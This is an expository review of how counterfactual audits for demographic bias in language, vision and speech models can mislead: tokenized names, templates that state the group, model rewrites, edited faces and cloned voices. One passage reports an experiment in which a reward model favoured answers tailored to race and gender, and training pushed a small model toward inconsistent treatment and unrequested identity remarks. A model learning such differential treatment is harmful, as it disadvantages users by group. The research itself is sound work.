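A tokenizer, the program that divides a model's text into tokens, may treat Emily as a single token but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. They found that 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among the more common names, 47.2 percent of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black people. The share was 64.8 percent for White men's names and 12.1 percent for Black women's.

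Rarer and longer names are more likely to be split into several tokens, but that doesn't explain the whole difference between Black- and White-associated names. For names of equal frequency and length, the odds that a Black-associated name was a single token were 0.42 times the odds for a White-associated one. An auditor who replaces a Black woman's name with a White woman's will therefore often replace several tokens with one.

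To test whether this matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one that the models split into two or three tokens. The names in each pair had the same race and gender associations and were similar in frequency and length. The researchers put them into prompts about fellowships, jobs, patients and loans, and read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" at an intermediate stage of the model's computation. The single-token name shifted 2 to 3 percentage points of probability towards adjectives that suited the task, such as words suggesting competence for a job or illness for a patient.

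The effect is small and did not reliably reach the output. By the last stage, the gap had shrunk for fellowships and changed direction for jobs and patients. One of the three main models showed the effect only for jobs and patients. Nayeem and Rafiei also note that a single-token name may have appeared more often in a model's training text, which only the developer can check. Their work establishes that name pairs differ in how a model represents them, but not that this difference produces the gaps audits report.

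Matching names by number of tokens would remove the difference, but it could also weaken the signal of race. If few Black women's names are single tokens, the ones that are may be names that many White women also have, so readers would be less likely to infer race from them.

### Popularity, status and the form of the question

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) also separates the effects of a name's rarity and race. The study asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, White and less stereotypically male. Gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and race. An auditor who compared a popular White name with a rare Black one would have combined the effects of popularity and race. The results also depended heavily on the sentence.

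Asking a model to choose between two names forces it to express a preference, however slight, and other formats can give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants made about as much difference as changing the demographic cues.

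Another way to investigate a null result is to check that the model inferred something from the name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* does this with ten Chilean surnames strongly associated with elite families, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare names carry no particular status, so they show whether a model treats any unusual surname as upper-class.

Eight models first spread 100 points across possible schools and universities for a person with a given surname. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones, and the gap reached 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight gave these institutions more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity cannot explain the association. The models then scored invented candidates with identical records but different surnames for university places,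 jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

The associations hardly showed in the scores. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the elite names' advantage was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, a limit the study had set in advance. The results for the other three were less certain, and the largest advantage was just under that limit. Models with stronger associations did not clearly favour elite names more. The correlation was 0.20, but eight models are far too few to estimate it well. Removing the explicit scoring weights did not reveal a clear preference for elite names either.

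This null result is more convincing than most because the study also measured whether the model detected the signal. A model that gives 62 more points to an elite surname has clearly detected it. But the invented candidates came with four explicit kinds of evidence, so a surname may have had little effect. Real applications are vaguer, and a model might rely more on status when it has less evidence.

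One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored candidates with surnames lower than candidates with no name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An auditor who compared a named candidate with an anonymous one would have measured mostly the effect of adding a name.

Of these name experiments, only the triage audit is known to use records of real people. Kong's profiles and the Chilean candidates were written for the experiments, and Bhetwal and colleagues used single sentences. The findings on nonsense words, popularity and status therefore show what can go wrong with a name swap, but they are weaker evidence of how large the problem is in real applications or medical notes.

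### Templates that state the group

A template can state a person's group outright instead of implying it with a name. This makes the signal clear, but people seldom write that way. English-language writers tend to mention that a president is Black and to leave out that a president is White. Linguists call this *markedness*: the group that readers assume by default goes unmentioned, and the others are labeled. The phrase "a White president" is therefore less common in the ordinary text used to train models.

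Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026) that this distorts audits. In the first version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), they describe training models from four families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then testing them on three sets of templates that named one of six racial groups. One set contained job definitions, such as what a cartoonist does, with a racial adjective added before the job. All of these definitions are neutral, so any other label is a mistake.

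On the first set of templates, most of the models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than for the average group. On the job definitions, every model was less likely to mistake a neutral sentence about a White person for a positive one. To check that the extra training had not caused this, the researchers asked four models for the label directly, and the pattern remained. They doubt that the models are biased against White people, and attribute the result to the mismatch between templates and ordinary writing.

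Several models made similar mistakes on sentences about African Americans. Markedness can't easily account for these mistakes, because writers do mention that someone is Black. If the oddness of mentioning that someone is White raises the error rate for one group, and prejudice raises it for the other, the two effects can cancel when the groups are compared. Suppose a model labels 10 percent of neutral sentences as negative when they don't mention race, and 16 percent when they mention either group. An auditor who compares only the "Black" and "White" versions will report no gap.

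The auditor therefore needs a third version with no racial term. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers found lower sentiment for text linked to White people and suggested that unspecified race was the better stand-in for that group. A fourth version with a harmless adjective, such as "a local cartoonist", would show how much adding any word changes the label.

Their explanation is still a hypothesis because they tested it only indirectly. Models may instead learn a negative association with the word "White" itself because it appears online mainly in arguments about racism. The size of the effect in current systems is also uncertain. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of false negative labels averaged about 21 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 2 points for the smaller but newer Llama 3. It was only 4 points for one of the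 oldest and smallest models, so the gap has not shrunk steadily as newer models have appeared.

Kohankhaki and colleagues report that Blodgett and other researchers had already identified the problem with marked groups in 2021, when they examined four widely used bias benchmarks: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender. Besides text made unnatural by markedness, the 2021 study found poorly defined stereotypes, mismatched pairs and failures of logic. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reworded published templates without changing their meaning to test whether the measured bias would stay the same, and concluded that measuring bias with templates is unreliable.

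A stated group can also clash with the text that follows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 questions from a medical exam set. They tested six combinations of sex and race on six models. Compared with the question alone, the answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 cases, or 20.3 percent.

People had written the exam questions, but the opening sentence the program added often made no sense. The program used an age of 45 whenever it found no age to copy, even when the patient was a newborn. In one example, it introduced a 45-year-old man before a question about the statistics of a published study, which had no patient to introduce. The researchers call their method a stress test rather than a clean intervention, and the 20.3 percent includes the effect of a confusing opening as well as any effect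 of race or sex. Comparing the six openings with one another would be fairer, since all six are equally out of place.

### Rewriting by a language model

A model that rewrites the whole text can avoid the awkwardness of a template, but it may do so by changing the meaning. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to pick a replacement that changes the demographic attribute and reads naturally. The prompt's example turns "young researcher" into "senior researcher". The candidates to replace "young" included "old", "elderly" and "over-60". "Senior" is the most natural of them, but a senior researcher is one of high rank. An auditor who used this pair to test for age bias would partly be testing whether a system prefers people in higher-ranking jobs.

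This is a general problem with asking for fluency. When a model picks the most natural phrase to describe an older, female or Black person in a given job, that phrase often contains an assumption about the person. Grammar checks and fluency scores won't catch the assumption, because the phrase is fluent.

The generator may also choose the comparison group. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) produced 15,175 counterfactual posts by letting a language model choose which group to substitute for the one mentioned, and 21,562 by requiring it to use terms from a fixed list. An auditor who uses a list knows beforehand which groups the test will cover. If the generator chooses, it also determines how often each group appears, and a group that it seldom chooses will hardly be tested.

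Some researchers avoid generating counterfactuals with a model where they can. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* trains models to respond consistently to people of different races and genders, which requires swapping the demographic terms in a great many responses. It makes these swaps with fixed rules because a model call would be expensive and "could itself introduce demographic changes".

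The rules replace words such as "she", "mother" and "Black" with their counterparts, and use the neighbouring words to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". They do not change quotations or phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine". Applying the rules twice restores the original text. Rewriting twice with a language model may not. In the film-review experiment by Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o did not restore the typing errors it had corrected.

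Fixed rules make mistakes too. In one of the paper's examples, the swap turns a man's advice to his son into a woman's advice to her daughter, although nobody asked to change the child's gender. The rules also ignore names, so Lakeisha Brooks would keep her name in a sentence that now described her as White. But anyone who reads the rules can predict these errors and search for them, whereas no rule describes the choice that improved the career gap in Brooks's application.

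The same researchers did use a language model to write the prompts for their training data. Kimi K2.5 took real questions from public collections and wrote a version for each race or gender, and was told to change as little as possible. A second model, GPT Sol 5.6, checked that each pair was natural and valid, and decided whether the answer should depend on the group. It judged that 1,737 of the 2,582 pairs should get the same answer, 379 should get different answers (such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers), and 466 could reasonably get either. So in about a third of the pairs, different answers would not by themselves have been a sign of bias.

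A second model may miss what the first one adds if both have learned similar associations. The paper also gives a reason to expect models to write differently for different groups. The researchers had a reward model, of the kind developers use in training, score identical answers to two versions of a question that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. It scored the answer higher under the "White" version in 69.0 percent of comparisons and under the "male" version in 73.8 percent. It also scored answers higher when they were written for the group named in the prompt.

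That bonus rewards a model for tailoring its answers to race and gender. The researchers started with a small model that treated the groups alike and had been tuned only on text without references to people. After ordinary training with the reward model, its answers to the two groups differed more. Three other language models, acting as judges, rated the answers less consistent in substance, assumed ability and tone, and found more unrequested remarks about the person's identity. Mitigation slowed these changes but did not prevent them.

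These were answers to questions, not rewrites of existing documents, and the experiment trained only one small model. But the generators that auditors use have typically gone through similar training. A model that learned to use a different tone with Black and White users would probably also do so when rewriting a job application for each of them. That would be a problem for the double rewrite, which removes a generator's tendencies only if they are the same in both directions.

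Rewriting can also leave cues to the original group in the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés after the identifying details had been removed. A rewrite that changes the stated group but keeps the applicant's prose may therefore give the audited system conflicting signals. If the generator rewrites the prose as well, the auditor has to check whether the new prose resembles how people in the other group write.

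### Generated dialect and speakers' own usage

This question arises most directly with dialect. The same pain-management paper cites evidence that language models make covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. To test a system for this, an auditor needs the same content in two dialects. Text collected from speakers is authentic but may also differ in subject. Generated text can keep the subject constant, but it uses the model's version of the dialect.

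Changing a sentence's dialect can also change its meaning. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. A generator that adds "be" to make a sentence sound like the dialect can turn a claim about what someone is doing now into a claim about what they usually do.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared text that models had written in the dialect with a human dataset. The generated text contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing and was more positive in sentiment than the human text. According to the study, this can produce melodramatic portrayals that are as far from real usage as hostile ones.

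Either fault would distort an audit, and the two could bias the result in opposite directions. Suppose a hiring system takes 0.05 off an applicant's score for dialect grammar and adds 0.04 for an upbeat tone. If the generator makes the dialect version more upbeat, the auditor will find a gap of 0.01 and may conclude that the system hardly reacts to dialect. If the generator adds a story about a hard childhood and the system also marks that down, the gap could exceed 0.05, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the story's penalty to the grammar.

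Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for generated text in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They had 228 Black Americans judge text that models had written in African American English. With suitable prompts and examples, the models produced text that the participants found about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech.

The two results are compatible. Sandoval and colleagues gave their models examples to follow, which probably helped. Readers who judge one passage at a time may also find each believable, even though the passages together return to the same few themes more often than real speakers do. An audit uses the whole collection, so the auditor should check the range of topics and the tone across all the passages, as well as the authenticity of each.

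Authenticity also depends on the occasion. In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, Sandoval and colleagues found that participants tended to want models to use mainstream American English in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones. The survey covered what people want from a model, not how they write themselves, but it suggests caution about a generated job application or insurance claim written entirely in dialect. A system might mark down such a document because applicants seldom write that way, much as a template's "White president" may confuse a model because writers seldom use the phrase.

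Even when readers judge generated text authentic, a system may react to features they overlook, so an audit could give different results on generated and collected text. To check, the auditor could ask speakers of the dialect to rewrite a sample of the files in their own words, keeping the facts the same, and run the audit on both their versions and the generator's. If both show a similar gap against the mainstream text, the auditor can reasonably use the generator on the remaining files. If the gaps differ, the speakers' versions are the better evidence, and comparing them with the generated ones will show what the generator added.

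## Evidence from images: edited and generated faces

An auditor who edits text can list the words that changed, but can't make such a list for an edited photograph. Photographs are hard to compare even before anyone edits them, because real pictures of men and women differ in much more than gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much these differences affect bias scores. They took four collections of photographs that researchers often use to test for gender bias (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE), reduced each picture to one kind of information, and trained classifiers to guess the person's gender from that information alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

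| What the classifier received | Correct guesses (range over the four collections) |
|---|---|
| A list of the objects in the picture | 70.6–81.3% |
| The picture with the person blacked out | 58.3–66.3% |
| A coarse grid of colours | 56.3–68.0% |
| A coarse grid of brightness | 49.9–60.1% |

To find out whether the surroundings also affect bias scores, they altered the photographs in simple ways. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10 to 30 percent of the objects, or blurred the background. A separate study with human viewers confirmed that none of this affected whether people could recognise the person's gender. The researchers then asked vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, and they calculated

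change = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|

The lightest blur changed mPLUG-Owl3's bias score on COCO-gender by 175 percent, but LLaVA-1.5's by only 6 percent. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed scores by 1 to 49 percent. Even large changes in brightness usually changed scores by less than 10 percent, so the models did not react strongly to every alteration. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased.

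The percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because many of the original scores were small. A score that goes from 0.010 to 0.0275, or to −0.0075, has changed by 175 percent. Black patches also make a picture look odd, and a model may react to that as well as to the missing object. The experiment shows that the scores are fragile, but it doesn't support Hirota and colleagues' stronger conclusion that current benchmarks measure responses to the surroundings "rather than actual gender bias".

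They recommend reporting each bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. They consider a model with a score of 0.05 that shifts by 10 percent more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 that shifts by 50 percent. They suggest combining the two as score × (1 + α × shift), where α sets the weight on stability. With the shifts written as 0.1 and 0.5, the first model gets the lower combined score only if α is greater than 2, so the choice of α can decide which model looks better.

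Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing because a generator can add its own biases. Other researchers had already used generative editing to hold the surroundings fixed, and their results show why the concern is reasonable.

### Early attempts to hold the picture fixed

Denton and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiles. On real photographs of unsmiling celebrities, it wrongly detected a smile in 19.0 percent of those with heavy makeup and 12.3 percent of those without. The difference might come from the makeup or from anything else that tends to go with it. Generated faces should have isolated the effect of makeup, but moving faces in the direction that added makeup sometimes also changed the length or colour of the hair, or made beards appear or disappear. The generator had learned from photographs in which these features go together.

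They set two conditions for what they called the *social validity* of such images. Each image has to look realistic, and the difference between two images has to match what people perceive as a change in the attribute. Adding grey hair when making a face look older meets the second condition, but giving a face new hair when adding makeup does not. They also warned against interpreting the changes as causes and effects, because their generator, unlike later ones built on causal graphs, had learned only which features occur together. They proposed asking people which differences they noticed but left this for future work. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected such ratings the following year.

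In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) studied everyday scenes instead of portraits, using COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs in which men are over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens. To measure a model's bias, they removed the gendered words from a caption and took the 25 pictures the model ranked as the best match. They then divided each gender's share of those pictures by its share of the whole collection. The score is the logarithm of the larger ratio. A simple program that matched captions by counting words, and had no information about gender, scored 0.29. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to captions, scored 0.28.

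To break the link between gender and scene, Smith and colleagues cut out the person, used an editing model to change the person's gender with instructions such as "Make this person more feminine", and pasted the result back into the scene. Because many edits were poor, they made 16 for each photograph and accepted an edit only if enough of its closest matches, found with CLIP, were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. Only 3,973 of 11,541 photographs had an acceptable version for both genders.

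CLIP recognised the intended gender in 83.9 percent of the edits before filtering and 95.5 percent afterwards, compared with 93.6 percent for the original photographs. The 95.5 percent figure is weak evidence of quality because CLIP also chose which edits to keep. If an edited man is easier to recognise than a real one, the edit may have exaggerated signs of masculinity. Smith and colleagues called this risk "stacking biases" and gave pink clothes and beards as examples.

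On a gender-balanced set of the original photographs, CLIP's bias score was 0.26, meaning the more common gender made up about 65 percent of the top 25 results. On the edited pictures it was 0.23, or about 63 percent. Smith and colleagues concluded that much of the bias measured in such models comes from the scenes, but this is hard to reconcile with so small a drop. Every edited scene appears twice, once with a man and once with a woman, so a model that responded only to scenes would tend to retrieve both and score close to zero. Something about the person, either gender or flaws in the editing, was still affecting the ranking.

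A generator told to change a person's gender may also change the clothing, pose or setting to fit its own stereotypes. Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) named this effect *bias leakage* in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*. To address it, they masked the images so that the generator repaints only the area where one model's outline of the person overlaps another model's outline of the visible skin. They made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 photographs and tested how often a CLIP model recognised the gender.

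| Pictures | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.4% | 92.8% | 14.4 points |
| Masked edits | 92.3% | 97.2% | 5.0 points |
| SocialCounterfactuals, an earlier set of fully generated images | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.5 points |

Sirotkin and colleagues note that their edits reproduce the pattern in real photographs better than the fully generated images do, but about two thirds of the gap still disappeared. One likely reason is that generators produce men and women who are easier to tell apart than real ones, which would make a system look more accurate and fairer than it is. The mask keeps the generator from changing clothes and backgrounds, but, as Sirotkin and colleagues acknowledge, the generator may still add makeup or a beard inside the repainted area.

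They also tested software that rates how good or realistic an image looks. One program gave the fully generated images an average of 4.49 and the real photographs 3.76, so a high rating from it does not show that an image resembles a photograph.

### Face-only edits of real photographs

Newer editing models follow written instructions far more closely. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, published in January 2026, used one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, to build a dataset called FOCUS. The researchers chose 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). They used the model to make ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman of each of five races, for a total of 480 images. They instructed it to change only the face, but allowed changes to hairstyles and accessories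 where the new face would otherwise look wrong.

The researchers checked the edits in several ways:

- They compared versions of the same photograph pixel by pixel. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it.
- They had GPT-4o identify the race and gender in a subset of the images. It matched the intended race in 97.9 percent and the intended gender in all of them.
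- They had a model label each expression as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1 percent of the versions, the label differed from the most common one for that photograph. Leaving these versions out barely changed the results of the test most likely to depend on expression.
- They checked whether a new face on an unchanged body affected the results. The gaps between men and women were about a third larger when the edited gender clashed with the original body and clothing than when it matched.

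Most of the pixel change could lie outside the face, even though the average change per pixel is larger inside it. If the face fills a tenth of the picture, the changes inside it contribute 0.1 × 0.141 = 0.014 to the average for the whole picture, and the changes outside contribute 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.020. We can't tell from the average whether the change outside the face is harmless noise spread thinly over every pixel or something like a new collar or a pair of earrings.

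In the three parts of REFLECT, the accompanying set of tests, a model compares two versions of the same photograph, assigns a salary band and an education level to a single image, and recommends a salary after seeing a portrait and a short biography. The researchers ran it on five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

In the two-image test, the models mostly chose the man when asked who probably earned more. On safety, when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, they mostly chose the woman. The income answers were also more lopsided. For an average pair of groups, Gemini chose the same group 93 percent of the time on income and 68 percent on safety. Black women lost nearly all of their income comparisons. With the same images, an auditor would have reported a bias towards men or towards women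 depending on which of the two questions they asked.

Neither result shows how the models would treat people. The models were prompted to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes", so a model that picks the man as the higher earner may be accurately describing a common stereotype. Refusals and inconsistent answers also removed 13 percent of the income comparisons and 35 percent of the safety comparisons.

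The other two tests come closer to real decisions, and their results are weaker. The researchers estimated how much the results depended on which photographs they had chosen. In the two-image test, the gender gap was distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. When models judged one image at a time, it was distinguishable in only one of eight. The researchers put more weight on a measure of how far the whole pattern of answers differs between groups, and its intervals excluded zero every time. But that measure cannot be negative, and chance differences push it above zero, so intervals that exclude zero are little evidence of a real difference between groups.

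Portraits had no clear effect on GPT-5's salary recommendations. Of the 18 tests for race, gender and their combination in each occupation, only one was significant, about what chance would produce. Llama 3.2's recommendations differed by race in all six occupations. As in the experiments with names, asking a model to choose between two people brought out preferences that hardly appeared when it judged each person separately.

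### Changing the editor

If an audit measures the audited system, its result should hold when the image generator changes. FOCUS includes a small test of this. OpenAI's image model produced the same ten versions of 12 of the photographs, two per occupation, and three of the models answered the single-image questions again. The table shows how often the two editors produced gaps in the same direction for an occupation.

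| Model | Salary, gender gap | Salary, race gap | Education, gender gap | Education, race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Two unrelated sets of results would agree about half the time, and five of the 12 figures are exactly 50 percent. The researchers describe the test as initial evidence that their findings do not depend on one editor. The table supports that for only some combinations.

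The disagreement may come from the small sample rather than the editors. With only two photographs per occupation, many of the gaps were probably close to zero, and a small gap can easily change sign. Running the first editor again with a different random seed would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the two runs also disagreed half the time, the problem would be the small sample. If they agreed, the choice of editor would matter, and an audit with a single editor would be partly a test of that editor.

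### What editors change without being asked

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (February 2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues tested the generators themselves. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They gave each portrait to three editors with published model files (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) with 20 different instructions, producing 5,040 images. Ten instructions concerned occupations, such as presenting the person as a senior executive or a cleaner, and ten concerned vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair or waiting for free meals. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender, so any change in these was off-target.

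Two AI models compared each edited image with the original and rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71 percent of the images, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people. The models also rated apparent race as at least partly changed in 14 percent of the images of Indian people and 1 percent of those of White people.

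These rates probably overstate what people would notice. Seo and colleagues had 30 people rate 500 of the same images, with three people for each image. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 means much lighter, the AI raters' averages for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, and the human averages from 3.18 to 3.22, so people saw about a third as much lightening. The instructions to the AI raters also stated the race of the person in the portrait, which could have affected their judgments. But the human ratings also differed significantly by race, with more lightening for non-White people, so the difference between groups doesn't depend on the AI raters alone.

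The editors lightened 44 percent of the White portraits, which suggests that they brighten pictures in general, perhaps because an executive's portrait usually has studio lighting. As with the double rewrite of text, comparing edited images only with other edited images, as FOCUS does, removes a general effect like this but not the extra lightening of Indian and Black faces.

The extra lightening would also distort a *baseline edit*, the image equivalent of a paraphrase baseline, which makes a change that should not matter, such as a different shirt. Suppose that a system recommends $1,000 more for each shade of lighter skin and reacts to nothing else. Editing a photograph of a Black man to make him look White lightens his skin by four shades and raises the recommendation by $4,000. The baseline edit changes his shirt but also lightens his skin by one shade, which adds $1,000. The auditor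 subtracts this $1,000 from the $4,000 and reports $3,000, a quarter less than the true effect. If the audit starts from a photograph of a White man whose skin tone the baseline edit does not change, the auditor reports the full $4,000.

A baseline edit is useful only if the auditor has measured skin tone before and after it. Unintended changes in skin tone can also weaken the demographic edit. If the editor makes the "Black" version of a portrait lighter than the auditor intended, race is less apparent and the measured gap shrinks.

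Editors can also fail to make the requested change. Step1X-Edit made little or none of it in 21.6 percent of cases, and Seo and colleagues think the AI raters may have missed some failures. If an instruction to change someone's race fails this way, the auditor compares two almost identical pictures and finds no bias.

The researchers tried to prevent unwanted changes by adding a description of the person to the instruction, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones". They report that this lowered FLUX's race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 0.06 for White ones. The size of these reductions is doubtful. The reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups, but FLUX's mean score was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so the mean could not have fallen by more than 0.62 over the whole sample. The descriptions also made the editor less likely to carry out the requested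 change.

It is unknown how often the FOCUS images have this problem. They were edited with a different, commercial model, which was prompted to keep the lighting and everything except the face the same. But the model was also prompted to give the face a new skin tone, so judging how much of the change in skin tone was excessive requires first deciding how much was appropriate.

### What each check can detect

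Comparing pixels, running a classifier and asking people each catch different faults.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | A new background, or a person who has moved | A small but telling change, such as earrings; an exaggerated face |
| Classifier or vision-language model | An edit that failed to change the apparent race or gender | Exaggeration, which makes the group easier to recognise; any feature nobody asked it to check |
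| Human raters | Changes in how old, wealthy or attractive a person seems; unnatural images | Faint traces of editing that a model may react to; anything they have no question about |

Automatic filters have improved but still let many faults through. In *Counterface*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) built pairs of faces to test face recognition systems, changing features such as hair, makeup and facial hair, not race or gender. Their programs accepted a pair only if the edit looked natural, kept the identity, made the requested change, and changed no other feature on a fixed list, except a few that the researchers had allowed to change with it. From 144,000 candidates they assembled 11,821 pairs, stopping at 75 for each combination of feature and demographic group. In a follow-up survey of 1,583 pairs, people judged that 96.9 percent showed the same person but only 84 percent met all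 the requirements.

Changing race or gender is harder because nobody has a fixed list of what should stay the same. Ramesh and colleagues could require that new makeup not change the hair. An auditor who edits a White woman to look Black has to decide whether her hair should change too, and FOCUS left that decision to the editor.

### Edited faces and the original photographs

An auditor also needs to know whether a system treats edited faces as it treats photographs, and existing comparisons don't settle this. Smith and colleagues found slightly lower bias scores on edited pictures than on the photographs they came from, and Sirotkin and colleagues found a much smaller gap in accuracy. In the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, skin colour appeared to be the source of errors with real portraits but not with generated faces. Each of these differences may have arisen because editing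 removed misleading surroundings, as intended, or because it produced faces that are easier to process than real ones.

FOCUS compared its images with VisBias, a set of uncontrolled real photographs, using one model, Gemini. Gemini's salary answers varied more by gender and race on VisBias, a difference FOCUS attributes to the surroundings. But the two sets show different people in different settings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of editing from the effect of using different photographs. The paper gives no results for the 48 original photographs.

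Those originals would allow a more direct test. Suppose one of the 48 shows a White male lawyer. The ten versions include a White man, so the auditor can give the audited system both the untouched photograph and that version. Because the editor was supposed to change nothing that matters, any difference in the output measures the effect of editing itself. Repeating this for people of every group would show whether editing affects some groups more than others. If editing changes the salaries assigned to Black professionals but not those assigned to White professionals, the auditor should subtract that difference, or find a better editor, before attributing a racial gap to the system.

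## Evidence from speech: synthetic, converted and cloned voices

Suppose Lakeisha Brooks applies for the payroll job through a recorded interview. The recording contains her words, pitch, accent, speaking rate and timbre, the tone colour that lets a friend recognise her. It also contains her voice quality, such as whether her voice is breathy or creaky, and traces of the room, microphone and phone line. A listener or model may infer her gender, age, race, region and mood from any of these.

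An auditor can delete a name from a text or black out a face in a photograph. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, points out that the features of speech cannot be removed this way because they overlap in one continuous signal, and trying to remove one tends to damage the others. The survey also cites evidence that the compression on phone calls degrades women's speech more than men's, so sending two voices down the same line may change one more than the other.

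### Three ways to generate a voice

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Where the accent and rhythm come from |
|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | A text, and a choice or description of a voice | The synthesiser |
| Voice conversion | A recording of one person, and a target voice | Mostly the person in the recording |
| Voice cloning | A text, and a short recording of the target speaker | The cloning system, which tries to imitate the target speaker |

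Suppose an auditor records a man from Mumbai and uses conventional voice conversion to change the recording to the voice of a woman from Chicago. The result has the woman's timbre but keeps the man's vowels, stress and rhythm, so the accent stays the same. That is useful in a test of gender, but it rules the method out for a test of accent. Engineers treat accent conversion as a separate task.

Voice conversion can also change a single feature. In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) converted recordings to the same speaker's voice and altered only the voice quality, producing breathy and creaky versions of each sentence. Such edits matter for an audit because research has linked creaky voices, especially women's, with lower ratings of competence and employability.

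### Accents that listeners do not recognise

Companies that sell synthetic voices label them by accent, and an auditor may trust these labels without checking them. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested the labels of two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, in *It's not a representation of me*. They generated 58 stock voices and played them to 250 people. Each person heard only voices labelled with their own accent, without knowing this, and chose the accent from a list of five. The table shows how often the listeners agreed with the label.

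| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most listeners who disagreed thought the voice was American or British. An auditor who used these ElevenLabs voices to compare Indian with American English would mostly have compared two sets of voices that sound American or British. This is the weak "first stage" that Rose describes for names. If a system took 10 points off for an Indian accent but recognised one only as often as these listeners did, the audit would find a gap of 1.2 points. The voices date from 2024, and both services have probably changed since then, but the check is easy enough to repeat for every new set of voices. *VoiceBBQ* avoided the worst of the problem by using only American and British accents.

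Cloning a real speaker can change their accent. Michel and colleagues also cloned people from the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection of English speakers from many countries. Listeners with the same accent rated how accurately the clones reproduced the original accents. The average was 69 percent for Speechify and 78.5 percent for ElevenLabs. The researchers then cloned 26 people and played them the results. Several said that Speechify had neutralised their accent or given them a different one. Others felt that ElevenLabs had exaggerated theirs, though one said the clone had reproduced a stumble in the original reading. ElevenLabs produced both the least recognisable stock accents and the more faithful clones, so an auditor can't judge a company's clones by its stock voices, or the reverse.

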